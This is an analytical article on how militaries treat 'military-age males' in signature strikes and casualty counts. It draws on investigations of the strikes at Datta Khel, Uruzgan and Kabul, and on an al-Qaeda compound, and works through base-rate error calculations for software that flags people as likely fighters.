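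A captain in the Armored Corps described the rule differently. The Jerusalem Post, reporting on testimony from more than ten soldiers, quotes him as saying that anyone who crossed a line the army had drawn counted as a threat. He mentioned neither sex nor age. He also said that there were "no clear rules of engagement" and that company and battalion commanders could set their own. Orders may therefore have varied between units, and it is unclear from the sergeant's account how common his version of the rule was.

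His order combined sex, apparent age and location, none of which is hostile conduct or a fighting role. An army can close an area and warn people to stay out, but a civilian who walks in is still a civilian. The warning fire makes the order harder to defend. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. A tank crew could evidently fire at a wall and watch what people did next, since the orders called for that with women and children. The army would have to explain why it was not feasible with men.

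In response to the report, the Israeli army told the newspaper that all its actions comply with international law and that it directs them only against military targets and terrorists. It added that it warns civilians in military areas and that the zone is vital to preventing attacks like that of 7 October 2023. It did not address the order about adult men. CNN asked the army specifically about testimony of a shoot-to-kill policy in the zone and received no answer.

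Breaking the Silence criticizes the army's conduct in the Palestinian territories, and its witnesses are anonymous. But journalists had more than its transcripts to rely on. CNN interviewed soldiers, and The Guardian's *Israel military razed Gaza perimeter land to create ‘kill zone’, soldiers say* draws on interviews with four of the group's witnesses. In May 2026 the Israeli broadcaster Channel 13 aired further testimony, about military operations in Gaza generally. Soldiers said they had orders to kill any man they encountered, whatever his age, according to The Online Citizen's *Israeli soldiers describe shoot-on-sight orders for men in Gaza, investigation finds* (2026).

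### Classifying the dead

The best-known claim about military-age males in the US campaigns is about how the dead were counted after a strike. In May 2012, the New York Times article *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012) reported that President Obama had accepted a disputed method of counting civilian casualties. Several administration officials said that the method in practice classed every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant, with an exception only if explicit intelligence showed after his death that he was innocent. An article on the website of Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, traces the method to the Bush administration.

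This counting method reverses the presumption of civilian status in Article 50. The article governs attacks, not record-keeping, so the method did not breach it directly. But it is odd for a government to presume that a man is a civilian when deciding whether to attack him and that he was a combatant when counting the dead.

The exception was also hard to satisfy, because someone had to identify a dead man before they could prove him innocent. In a signature strike the attacker did not know who he was beforehand, and the United States had few people in the tribal areas of Pakistan who could go and ask. His family might know, but a relative's word was not the "explicit intelligence" that the exception required.

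Officials defended the method as simple logic. They said people in an area of known terrorist activity, or found with a senior al-Qaeda figure, were "probably up to no good", and that al-Qaeda was too paranoid to let strangers near it. One official said that "innocent neighbors don't hitchhike rides in the back of trucks" heading for the border with guns and bombs. That argument is persuasive about a truck full of bombs, but the method covered every man in the strike zone, which could include a neighbour across the lane, a driver hired for the day or a guest who didn't know who else was in the house.

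Some current and former officials doubted the resulting numbers. In June 2011 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said there had not been "a single collateral death" for nearly a year, a claim ProPublica linked to the counting method. In 2012 a senior official put the number of civilians killed by drones in Pakistan under Obama in the "single digits". Three former senior intelligence officials told Becker and Shane that they found this hard to believe. An administration official from outside the CIA called the agency's approach "guilt by association" and complained, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

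The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, answered the claim on 1 July 2016, when it released casualty figures for strikes outside the main war zones. In a footnote, ODNI's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) states that "Males of military age may be non-combatants" and denies that the government deems all such men near a target to be combatants.

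The denial does not contradict the 2012 report. Becker and Shane had described a rule with an exception, so in their account too the government did not count every man as a combatant. The footnote is also in the present tense, so it does not cover what the CIA did in 2012.

The main text goes further. ODNI wrote that its figure for non-combatant deaths includes people for whom there is "an insufficient basis for assessing that the deceased is a combatant". This is the opposite default, since it counts a man of unknown status as a civilian. The government may have changed its method between 2012 and 2016, or the officials who spoke to the New York Times may have been describing a habit rather than a policy. Analysts may also have applied the new default but still treated a man's age and presence near a target as a sufficient basis for assessing him as a combatant. ODNI published no figures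 for individual strikes, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

Breaking the Silence alleges a similar practice in Israel. It told the Associated Press that the army has a "retroactive incrimination process", which automatically counts Palestinians killed by its troops as militants even if they were unarmed. AP's *New details but no answers a year after an Israeli strike* (2026) describes a case with some of these features. After Israeli fire killed 22 people at Nasser Hospital in August 2025, the army said six of them had links to Hamas. An Israeli soldier privy to discussions of the army's response told AP that none of the six had been the intended target, and that officers search for militant links among the dead after high-profile strikes. AP had earlier found that two of the six were medical or emergency workers and that another was not on the hospital's list of casualties.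 The army did not address AP's questions and said it was still examining the incident.

The soldier describes officers looking for links after the event, not automatically counting everyone as militants, and their search can find real links. But officers who look only for evidence that the dead were militants will miss any evidence that they were civilians.

### Forecasting civilian deaths

It is harder to tell whether the same assumption affected forecasts before US strikes. Early in his presidency, Obama ordered that he would personally decide on any strike for which the CIA lacked "near certainty" that no civilians would die. Becker and Shane write that the order did not significantly change the drone program, partly because the counting method "did little to box him in".

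A method for counting the dead could weaken a rule about future strikes in two ways. Analysts might have used the same assumption in their forecasts, or they might have forecast honestly but been unable to see their errors in the after-strike records. Suppose a house holds a commander, four unknown men and no women or children. If the four might be civilians, the CIA cannot be nearly certain that no civilians will die, and the president has to decide. If they count as combatants, the forecast is zero civilian deaths and the strike goes ahead without his decision. Becker and Shane do not report which of these happened, and their sources described how the dead were counted.

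They report that in August 2009 Leon Panetta, the CIA director, warned the White House that a strike on Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, would not meet the standard, because Mehsud was with his wife at her parents' home. The White House told the CIA to fire anyway, and the strike killed him. This suggests that officials did apply the standard, at least on paper, when they knew that a woman was in the house. General James Jones, then national security adviser, also said that officials had called off many missions because the target had people around him. Neither account shows what officials did when the only other people present were unknown men.

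In *Military-Age Males in Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (2021), the political scientist Sarah Shoker argues that the category "military-age male" singled out men and boys for different treatment in wars against insurgents who wore no uniforms. She writes that officials then came to use it as shorthand for "combatant" when they assessed collateral damage, though the two terms were never strict synonyms. In her account, this came more from everyday judgments about risk than from any legal finding about who may be attacked.

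That would explain how the assumption could spread without anyone openly defending it. A patrol that searches every man at a checkpoint and waves the women through is using a crude rule, but an innocent man loses only ten minutes. Soldiers get used to the category because it is quick to apply and mistakes usually do little harm. When an analyst later uses it to decide whose death to count in a forecast, a mistake does much more harm, but the term is by then so familiar that people may not question it.

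The *Law of War Manual* contains a more limited discount for civilians who work in or on a military objective. When commanders judge whether the expected harm is excessive, they may consider the enemy's responsibility for putting those workers there. *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* (Voss, 2023) criticises this provision as ambiguous. The workers remain civilians, and their deaths still appear in the forecast, though perhaps with less weight. If an analyst leaves military-age males out of the forecast, whoever approves the strike has no way of knowing that there were deaths to weigh.

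### Why official and independent counts differ

In 2016, ODNI estimated that 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between January 2009 and December 2015 killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants, which would make civilians 2% to 5% of the dead. ODNI noted that non-governmental organisations' estimates of non-combatant deaths for the same period ranged from more than 200 to slightly more than 900. RFE/RL's *U.S. Says Air Strikes Outside War Zones Killed Up To 116 Civilians* gives a top estimate of 1,100. Even the lowest independent estimate is more than 70% above the highest official one. If ODNI's total for all deaths is about right, 200 to 900 civilian deaths would be roughly 7% to 37% of the dead.

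The government attributed the gap mainly to its better information. It had drone video, intercepts and human sources from before and after each strike, while the organisations relied on press reports and some field research. It also argued that militants planted false stories in the local press. Both points are reasonable, and the government probably knew things about some of the dead that no journalist could find out.

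But errors in the press can also make independent counts of civilian deaths too low. The Intercept (2014) complained that news outlets were still calling unidentified drone victims "militants" more than two years after the New York Times had revealed how officials used the word. An organisation that builds its count from such stories may copy the government's classification without knowing it. If so, the gap between the official count of civilian deaths and the true number is wider than it looks.

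Some of the disagreement is about law rather than facts. ODNI's definition of a non-combatant leaves out anyone who is "part of a belligerent party", and one of its signs of membership is doing the kind of work for the group that soldiers do in a regular army. A man who cooked for al-Qaeda could be a combatant in ODNI's count and a civilian in one that follows Melzer's guidance, even if both counters knew who he was and what he did. ODNI's definition also leaves out people whom the United States could target in "national self-defense", a category that the ICRC's reading does not include.

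The treatment of unidentified men could account for much of the remaining gap between the official and independent counts of civilian deaths, because the official count includes far more combatants than civilians. If one in ten of the people recorded as combatants was a civilian, the official civilian toll would rise from 64–116 to roughly 300–375, well inside the independent range. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's incomplete count of civilian deaths in Pakistan easily allows for an error of that size. Measuring the error would require comparing the two sets of records strike by strike, but ODNI released only totals.

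More recent US figures raise the same problem. In August 2026 the Pentagon acknowledged that its operations had killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025. Zahn and colleagues write in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (2026) that dozens more victims are unaccounted for. The Pentagon's total also leaves out everyone killed in the strikes on alleged drug boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). If the critics are right that there is no armed conflict with the drug gangs, the 61 people those strikes had killed by late October 2025 belong in the total and would raise it by about 40%.

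### How false records make a bad rule look accurate

A military that wants to know whether a signature works will look at who was killed in the strikes based on it. Suppose those strikes kill 200 men, of whom 80 were fighters and 120 were civilians, so only 40% of the dead were lawful targets. Investigators identify just 30 of the men, and find 20 fighters and 10 civilians. The signature's recorded accuracy then depends on how analysts count the other 170.

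| How analysts treat the 170 unidentified men | Apparent share of fighters |
|---|---|
| Record them as enemies | 95% |
| Leave them out | 67% |
| Record them as civilians | 10% |

None of these gives the true figure, but recording the men as enemies does the most to hide a bad signature. It also makes signatures hard to tell apart. If a second signature were half as good, only 40 of the 200 dead would be fighters. Investigators who cleared civilians at the same rate as before, one in twelve, would clear 13 men, and the apparent share of fighters would fall only from 95% to 93.5%. The surest way to raise that share is to investigate less, because every civilian whom nobody identifies is recorded as an enemy.

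This can affect policy even when no software is involved. Obama refused to allow signature strikes in Yemen after a strike there in December 2009 killed two neighbouring families along with its target, but he later changed his mind. By then, Becker and Shane write, signature strikes in Pakistan were killing many terrorist suspects, even when analysts had not been certain the suspects were present. The CIA could sometimes confirm by name that a wanted man had died, so some of those successes were real. But to judge whether to extend the practice, the president also needed to know how many other people it had killed, and the disputed counting method would have hidden many of those deaths.

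Software trained on records that contain this mistake would repeat it. To train a program to recognise fighters, developers give it past cases, each with features (sex, apparent age, location, phone contacts) and a label, "combatant" or "civilian". They adjust the program until its answers match the labels. If the records list every unidentified man as a combatant and every woman and child as a civilian, the simplest way to match the labels is to sort people by sex and age.

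The usual test would not catch this. Developers normally hold back some cases and check the program's answers against them, but record-keepers labelled those cases by the same method, so a program that has learned to mark adult men will score well. Adding more records of the same kind only makes the developers more confident. A high score shows that the program agrees with the record-keepers, which is little evidence of accuracy if they were guessing.

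The records also cover only people the military attacked. They leave out the thousands of men who behaved in much the same way but were never attacked, so a developer cannot use the records to work out how many of those men the program would wrongly mark. If a force then attacks the people the program marks and records the unidentified dead as enemies, its next records will seem to confirm that the program was right.

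A developer could avoid some of this by keeping "unidentified" as a separate label and testing only on people whose status someone had independently established. But those people are not a typical sample. In the Channel 13 programme, a soldier admitted shooting Yotam Haim, one of three Israeli hostages the army killed by mistake in December 2023. The army learned of that error because it could identify the dead men and because their families were demanding news of them. The dead at Nasser Hospital included journalists who worked for Reuters and AP, and AP was still pressing for answers a year later. A farmer who walks into an unmarked zone is much less likely to get that kind of attention, so even a carefully checked set of cases would contain too few people like him.

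Identifying a dead man takes investigators, and the Pentagon now has fewer of them. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, set up in 2023 to reduce civilian harm, went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. An assistant can read reports faster than the staff can, but it cannot identify a dead man if nobody has investigated who he was. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents, such as the February 2026 US attack on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

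## What investigations of particular strikes found

For most strikes on unnamed people, outsiders know only the place, the date and a disputed death toll. In a few cases, investigators have pieced together what the attackers saw, how they interpreted it and who was really there. Two of the four strikes below, on a gathering at Datta Khel in Pakistan in 2011 and on an al-Qaeda compound in January 2015, hit people the United States had not identified. The other two, in Uruzgan in 2010 and Kabul in 2021, were not officially signature strikes, and the US military justified both as self-defence. This section includes them because the people watching also inferred hostility from a pattern of behaviour, and because the military explained far more about them than the CIA has about any strike in Pakistan.

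### The gathering at Datta Khel, March 2011

On the morning of 17 March 2011, about forty men sat in two circles about 12 feet apart at an open bus depot in Datta Khel, a town in North Waziristan. They were holding a jirga, a traditional assembly for settling disputes, to decide who had rights to a chromite mine. According to *Living Under Drones*, a report by law clinics at Stanford and NYU, most were maliks, or government-appointed tribal leaders. Officials and members of the khassadars, a local police force, also attended, as did four men from a Taliban group that had to agree to any settlement. Ten days earlier, the maliks had told the nearest army post about the meeting. At about 10.45 a drone fired a missile into one of the circles, and at least one more missile hit the other.

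The CIA has never published what its operators saw. The main account of their reasoning comes from an unnamed US official, who described "a large group of heavily armed men" and said that some were clearly connected to al-Qaeda and that all "acted in a manner consistent with" al-Qaeda-linked militants. Woods (2013), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, takes this as a justification for a signature strike. Another official also rejected the idea that the gathering was harmless.

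Everything in that description could also be true of a lawful jirga. The khassadars were armed, but they worked for the Pakistani government. The journalist Pir Zubair Shah, who grew up in Waziristan, says the Taliban had taken over much of the policing and justice there. The two tribes had first brought the mining dispute to the Taliban, who referred it to the elders. The Taliban's presence therefore showed that the dispute mattered locally, but it was little evidence about the other men in the circles.

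The strike at Datta Khel was flawed because it relied on behaviour that fits civilians equally well. Calling behaviour "consistent with" militancy means only that militants sometimes behave that way. An analyst also has to ask how often other people do. In North Waziristan, armed men had ordinary reasons to meet in the open with Taliban among them.

The death toll is still disputed. The Associated Press's *AP investigation of US drone strikes in Pakistan* lists 42 dead: four Taliban, six tribal policemen and 32 other tribesmen. US officials counted roughly half as many, based on the people visible on their monitoring, and said all were militants. Taliban sources told a Pakistani newspaper at the time that 12 of 26 dead were theirs. The share of the dead who were not fighters is more than half by the Taliban's figures and about nine in ten by AP's.

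None of the investigators had good access. For the Associated Press's *New light on Pakistani drone wars death toll*, a reporter spoke to about 80 villagers at the sites of ten strikes, including this one. A farmer told him that there had been 42 caskets at the funeral and gave him the victims' names. The names are better evidence of the death toll than the number of caskets, because relatives told the Stanford and NYU researchers that they had buried whatever pieces of the bodies they could collect. Those researchers relied on nine witnesses, survivors and relatives, whom they interviewed in Islamabad. Ben Emmerson, who gathered information on drones for the UN, also went no nearer than Islamabad, on a three-day visit. In his 2014 report, he concluded that the overwhelming majority of the victims were reportedly civilians, but noted that the states responsible held most of the evidence that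 could settle such cases.

The political scientist Christine Fair has criticised the Stanford and NYU study and other studies as the work of organisations with an agenda against armed drones, and considers much of this research empirically weak. That objection is harder to make against AP, whose main finding across the ten strikes was that drones were killing far fewer civilians than many Pakistanis believed. AP still counted 38 dead civilians and tribal police at Datta Khel.

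Forensic Architecture's *Drone Strikes on a Jirga in Datta Khel* (2013) tried to reconstruct the attack by checking witness statements against satellite images from before and after it. The group had no photographs of the strike, and the missiles had landed on open ground, leaving little damage visible in the satellite images. But it pointed out that the jirga had begun the day before, so the drones over the town must already have picked it up. Nobody has explained why the CIA waited until the second day. If the operators did watch the first session, they had a night to ask the Pakistani army what the meeting was.

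The pattern may not have been the only reason for the strike. Associated Press (2011) reported that the US ambassador, Cameron Munter, asked Washington to call off the strike, but the CIA director, Leon Panetta, insisted on going ahead. A former aide said the CIA was retaliating for Pakistan's detention of one of its contractors, whom a court in Lahore had released the day before. Another US official denied this and said such decisions are based only on intelligence. A senior official also said the CIA thought it vital to kill the militants it was targeting. If the CIA was targeting particular men, its mistake was in what it assumed about everyone sitting with them.

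Pakistan's president, prime minister and army chief all condemned the attack. The United States has published no inquiry into it. Airwars updated its record of the strike in May 2026 and still lists the US position as "Not yet assessed".

### The Uruzgan convoy, February 2010

The Army's inquiry into the Uruzgan strike had most of what the Datta Khel investigators lacked. Major General Timothy McHale's file runs to about 2,000 pages and includes 57 interviews. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011), published after a freedom of information request, also provides a transcript of what the drone crew said to each other and over the radio. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) is the fullest study of the reasoning in the transcript.

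Before dawn on 21 February 2010, US special forces and Afghan troops landed near the village of Khod to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that fighters were gathering to attack them. A gunship then spotted three vehicles a few miles to the north, heading towards the village. The vehicles' only link to the messages was that they were in the same area, but the air controller on the ground said that "those vehicles are bad" and that his side would have to "work on trying to get enough to engage".

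He said this before the drone started following the vehicles. The gunship's cameras could not make out weapons, so the Predator crew in Nevada took over to find some. They watched for about three and a half hours, and Holder's account shows how they dealt with signs that did not fit.

| What the crew saw or heard | How the troops and crew read it | What was going on |
|---|---|---|
| Three vehicles travelling together before dawn | A convoy making a "definite tactical movement" | Hazaras, a minority the Taliban have persecuted, were travelling together in the dark for safety |
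| No weapons visible on the passengers | The men were hiding them under their clothes | The passengers had no weapons |
| Passengers getting out to pray | "This is definitely it, this is their force" | They were praying |
| Image analysts in Florida reporting children | "Adolescents", who would be just as dangerous with a weapon | There were children in the vehicles |
| The vehicles turning west, away from the troops | Fighters trying to outflank the troops, or to escape | The travellers were on their way to Kandahar |

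During the stop for prayer, the crew and the analysts also thought they could see two rifles. This misreading removed the main obstacle to an attack. Discounting contrary evidence was a more serious fault. The crew counted the absence of visible weapons against the passengers, although visible weapons would have counted against them too. It also treated driving either towards the troops or away from them as hostile. When the crew read the signs this way, nothing the passengers were likely to do could have cleared them.

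The rules of engagement allowed an attack in response to "hostile intent", meaning a threat of imminent force. Since 2005, however, US rules had stated that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", so the crew could keep describing the vehicles as an imminent threat as long as they might one day turn back towards Khod. The rules also required "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military one. The crew used the term for identifying only evidence of that status, as when they reported that they could not "PID weapons". McHale criticised this as a misunderstanding of the rules.

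At 8.46 two helicopters destroyed the vehicles, which were about 12 kilometres from the troops. The survivors did not run or fight. The helicopter crew stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The drone crew had the first report of women within six minutes and of children within 25. Village elders named 23 dead, while US investigators counted 15 or 16. The Army nevertheless made 23 compensation payments to the families of the dead, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. Another 12 people were wounded, including a woman and three children.

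McHale mostly blamed individuals and their headquarters. He found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force, and that the command posts had failed to analyse the information they received. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) adds that the ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander, reprimanded four officers, admonished two more and ordered changes to training. McHale found no breach of the law of war or of the rules of engagement.

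Holder thinks the problem was the task itself. The crew in effect had to establish the presence of weapons, military-age males and tactical movement. Holder believes they concentrated so hard on doing this that they never asked whether the passengers were fighters. When the vehicles turned west, the controller and the pilot discussed whether the vehicles were outflanking the troops or avoiding a fight, but both explanations depended on the passengers being Taliban. Holder does not accuse the crew of knowingly misdescribing civilians.

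The transcript supports much of this, particularly the controller's early remark about getting enough to engage. But the image analysts in Florida, watching the same video, reported children. The pilot passed this on as "possible children", although their original report had no such qualification, and the analysts later agreed to "adolescents". So the list did not by itself stop everyone who used it from noticing children. Who was watching and whose interpretation reached the commander also mattered. Holder wrote the study for Article 36, which campaigns for tighter limits on weapons, and accepts that one case cannot establish how common such reasoning is.

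### The hostages in the compound, January 2015

A US strike on a compound in January 2015 killed Warren Weinstein, an American aid contractor, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker, who were al-Qaeda's prisoners. President Obama announced their deaths that April and took responsibility for them. He said hundreds of hours of surveillance had led officials to believe that the compound belonged to al-Qaeda and that no civilians were in it.

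Officials correctly judged that al-Qaeda was using the compound, although they did not know that Ahmed Farouq, an American al-Qaeda leader killed in the strike, was there. They also wrongly believed that no civilians were present, even though the policy in force required near-certainty that none would be harmed. HuffPost's *Drone 'Signature Strike' Witness Responds To Obama Speech* quotes Obama describing that requirement in 2013 as "the highest standard we can set".

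The fault was that the operators never saw the hostages. The value of hundreds of hours of surveillance depends on whether the people inside ever come out. If someone living in a house has a one in twenty chance of being visible from above in any given hour, and the hours are independent, the chance of missing that person for 100 hours is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. A prisoner whose guards never let him outdoors will be missed however long the drone stays. Al-Qaeda had strong reason to keep its hostages out of sight, so an empty yard was very weak evidence that there were none.

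Obama initially concluded that the operation had followed the government's guidelines, and he ordered a full review. Outsiders have had little except the government's account to go on, so it is hard to tell whether anyone considered that a house used by al-Qaeda might hold prisoners. If the operators did follow the guidelines, the failure raises more concern about relying on rules written beforehand, because the operators could satisfy the rules and still kill people the rules were meant to protect.

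The same thing has happened to people who were not prisoners. In April 2011 a drone hit the guest room of a compound in Hasan Khel, in North Waziristan, where 20 militants were staying. Villagers told the Associated Press that it also killed two women and three children asleep in a nearby room. A US official said that nobody had observed women or children there before the strike. This may well be true, since the attack came before dawn.

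In September 2013 a strike on a vehicle in the Afghan district of Watapur killed six fighters and ten civilians, according to the UN mission in Afghanistan. The NATO-led force at first denied that civilians could have died, but under pressure from the mission it confirmed the deaths of a woman and a child. In findings that Emmerson quotes in his United Nations report, the mission criticised the force for apparently failing both to notice a group of women and children in the vehicle and to confirm the identities of the men travelling with the targeted fighter.

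Priyanka Motaparthy, a human rights specialist at Columbia University, described a worse case in an interview with Tamara Sepper. More than 100 people were sheltering in the basement of an apartment building in Mosul during the campaign against Islamic State. US forces watched the building for three days, saw no activity and assumed it was empty. Civilians have a strong reason to stay indoors during a bombardment, so an attacker looking for signs of them may see none.

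### The car in Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, US forces were watching for a second attack by the Afghan branch of Islamic State. They had intelligence that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. Drones followed one for about eight hours as its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, made several stops and loaded containers. The people watching concluded he was preparing a bomb, and a drone fired at the car when he reached home.

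Ahmadi worked for an aid organisation, and the containers held water. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The military first said it had stopped an imminent attack. Reporters who could visit the house and talk to his family and colleagues soon cast doubt on this, and within three weeks the Pentagon admitted the strike was a mistake.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike. Unlike the people who investigated the Datta Khel strike, he had access to the military's video and to the people who took part. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war. He also found that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, though he thought the child was easy to miss in real time.

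The error in Kabul was a series of misread signs. None of Ahmadi's stops would have looked very suspicious without the intelligence about a white Corolla. Once the watchers suspected him, each errand seemed to support the others, so eight hours of surveillance produced many observations that all depended on the same first guess. The watchers could have tested that guess by finding out where he worked. More video of him loading containers would not have tested it, because water and explosives would have looked much the same.

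Motaparthy notes that the military defended the decision by saying that it had "reasonable certainty" about the target and that events had been moving very fast. She is sceptical of the claim about speed, since the military describes itself as skilled in exactly such strikes. The watchers were under pressure after the airport bombing, and a real bomb would have killed many people. But they had eight hours, longer than the Uruzgan crew had, and nobody in either case abandoned the first interpretation.

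### Reviews of larger numbers of strikes

In 2021 the New York Times published a study of about 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths from air strikes. The lead reporter, Azmat Khan, obtained the files and visited many of the sites. According to Sepper's summary, the Pentagon had rejected about 1,100 of the reports (roughly 85%) as not credible and investigated them no further. Khan concluded that the true number of civilian deaths was "far higher than the Pentagon has acknowledged".

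The military rejected some reports because it had not logged every attack. Officials would tell people that no strike had taken place in their area when one had, particularly during the battle for Mosul, when there were many strikes a day. Motaparthy adds that when the military is unsure about someone's status, it presumes that the person was a lawful target.

When the military rejects a report that a strike killed a farmer, nobody asks which sign made him look like a fighter, and the next crew may rely on the same sign. The Times found that the same kinds of failure recurred, and Motaparthy says the military's internal studies had already identified some of them.

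Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, examined why US operations killed civilians. He found that misidentification accounted for a significant portion of the deaths in Afghanistan. In such cases the attackers hit what they were aiming at but were wrong about what it was, as in Uruzgan and Kabul. The other main cause is that attackers strike a real military target without knowing that civilians are there, or while underestimating how many there are, as in Hasan Khel, Mosul and the strike that killed Weinstein and Lo Porto.

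The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A smaller warhead might have saved the family in the next room at Hasan Khel, but it would not have saved Ahmadi, who was the target. More accurate missiles likewise reduce the harm around a target without making a mistaken choice of target less deadly. Claims about the precision of drones, such as John Brennan's in 2011, are therefore irrelevant when the attacker has misidentified the target. To prevent misidentification, an attacker needs better criteria or better evidence that a person meets them. To avoid harming civilians the camera missed, the attacker needs another source of information.

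Some strikes involve both causes. At Watapur, the force apparently failed to see women and children and also failed to check who the men were. Datta Khel may be another, if the CIA was aiming at a few real Taliban and treated the elders around them as militants too.

### Which strikes get investigated

Investigators choose cases because something seems to have gone wrong. Emmerson started with 37 strikes brought to his attention and kept the 30 in which there was a plausible sign that civilians had died, suffered serious injury or been in immediate danger. This selection suited his aim of establishing which strikes governments had a duty to explain, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate. Suppose that a signature leads to 100 strikes, of which 90 kill only fighters and ten kill civilians. If investigators examine eight of the strikes that killed civilians and two of the others, 80%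 of the strikes they examine will have killed civilians, compared with 10% of all the strikes.

The AP investigation comes closer to a fair sample, because its reporter visited the sites of ten of the deadliest recent strikes in North Waziristan whether or not there had been complaints about them. Villagers said that six of the ten killed no civilians. They described 138 of the at least 194 people killed as militants and 56 (29%) as civilians or tribal police. Leaving out a single strike, Datta Khel, lowers the share of civilians and police to 12%, so a sample of ten is far too small to give a reliable rate. Very deadly strikes may also differ from the rest, since a missile that hits a crowd is more likely to kill a bystander.

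Shah gives another example of a strike that seems to have gone as intended. In March 2012 a drone killed several Taliban commanders in South Waziristan. The Taliban acknowledged the deaths in a pamphlet, where they also complained that drones were hitting mosques and small children, but witnesses, families and security officials told reporters that this strike had killed no civilians. Shah describes it as a precise attack on known leaders, in contrast to Datta Khel, so it is stronger evidence for personality strikes than for signature strikes.

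There is also a bias in the other direction, because many mistakes never come to light. Khan told NPR (2022) that she had confirmed many civilian deaths in the war in Afghanistan from tombstones in desert graveyards. These deaths were missing from the UN's figures, and the families had never registered them with the government. The deaths of Ahmadi, in a capital city full of journalists, and of two Western hostages were much harder to miss. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so these cases show how errors arise but not how often.

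Looking only at failures also makes it hard to judge the reasoning that led to them. If the three vehicles in Uruzgan had been carrying Taliban, the crew could have said the same things about hidden rifles and flanking manoeuvres, and the strike would have counted as a success. The military would have had little reason to notice how weak the evidence was. Holder knows of no other armed drone operation whose records are public in such detail, and asks governments to release transcripts and video from strikes that nobody considers mistakes.

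## Error rates when software scores people as likely fighters

The calculation of how often a rule picks the wrong people is the same whether a drone crew applies a list of signs or a program scores everyone in a territory.

### How many of the people flagged are fighters

Three numbers matter: the base rate of fighters in the population (p), the false-alarm rate among civilians (f) and the detection rate (s), which is the share of fighters whom the rule flags. "Fighters" here means people whom an attacker may lawfully target. The chance that a flagged person is a fighter is

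p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

The top of the fraction is the fighters flagged, and the bottom is everyone flagged.

Suppose 500 of the 100,000 adults in a district, or 0.5%, are fighters. A program that classifies people as fighters or civilians detects 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians. It flags 450 fighters and 995 civilians, so only 31% of the people it flags are fighters. A force that attacked everyone flagged would kill more than two civilians for every fighter.

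If half the adults are men and all the fighters are men, a rule that flags every adult man would flag 50,000 people, of whom 1% would be fighters. It would find all 500 fighters, more than the classifier does. A military that reports only how many fighters its rule caught could therefore make this rule look perfect.

The proportion of fighters in the population matters as much as the quality of the software. In a camp with 500 fighters and 500 civilians, the same classifier would flag 450 fighters and five civilians, so 99% of the people flagged would be fighters. An accuracy figure from the camp would therefore be badly misleading if applied to the district.

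This is one reason to be careful with the confidence scores that software often attaches to its results. In *Techno-legal tinkering in war*, a thesis based on interviews with American and Dutch military practitioners, Klonowska (2026) warns that such scores do not translate directly into legal concepts of doubt. If trained on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, the classifier could score a man in the district at 99% when his real chance of being a fighter was 31%.

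### Combining several signs

A second sign can help a great deal. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the odds that an adult in the district is a fighter are 1 to 199. Each sign multiplies those odds by s/f, the number of times more common the sign is among fighters than among civilians. For the classifier, s/f is 90, which gives odds of 90 to 199, or a probability of 31%. For "adult man", s/f is only about 2.

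If a second sign is just as good and independent of the first, the odds that the person is a fighter rise to 8,100 to 199, a probability of 98%. Ten weak but independent signs, each only twice as common among fighters as among civilians, would together give a probability of 84%.

Independence here means that a civilian who shows one sign is no more likely than other civilians to show the next, and likewise for fighters. Real signs are often not independent. A lorry driver may travel at night, cross a border every week and carry several SIM cards, all because of his job. Counting these as three separate pieces of evidence would overstate how likely he is to be a fighter.

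| Rule applied to the district | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adult man" | 500 | 49,500 | 1% |
| One classifier | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| Two equally good signs, independent | 405 | 10 | 98% |
| Two equally good signs, half of the civilians with the first also showing the second | 405 | 498 | 45% |

In the last case, an analyst who wrongly assumed the pieces of evidence were independent would report 98% certainty when the true figure was 45%. The people watching Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul made this mistake informally when they counted each errand as separate evidence.

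### SKYNET and Pakistani phone records

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to measure error rates of this kind. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces NSA slides, dated June 2012, about a search for couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The analysts knew a few couriers' phones and wanted to find others whose owners "behave similarly". Their method reduced each phone's records to 80 features, many of them about travel, and compared about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan. Unlike link analysis, it ignored who had called the known couriers.

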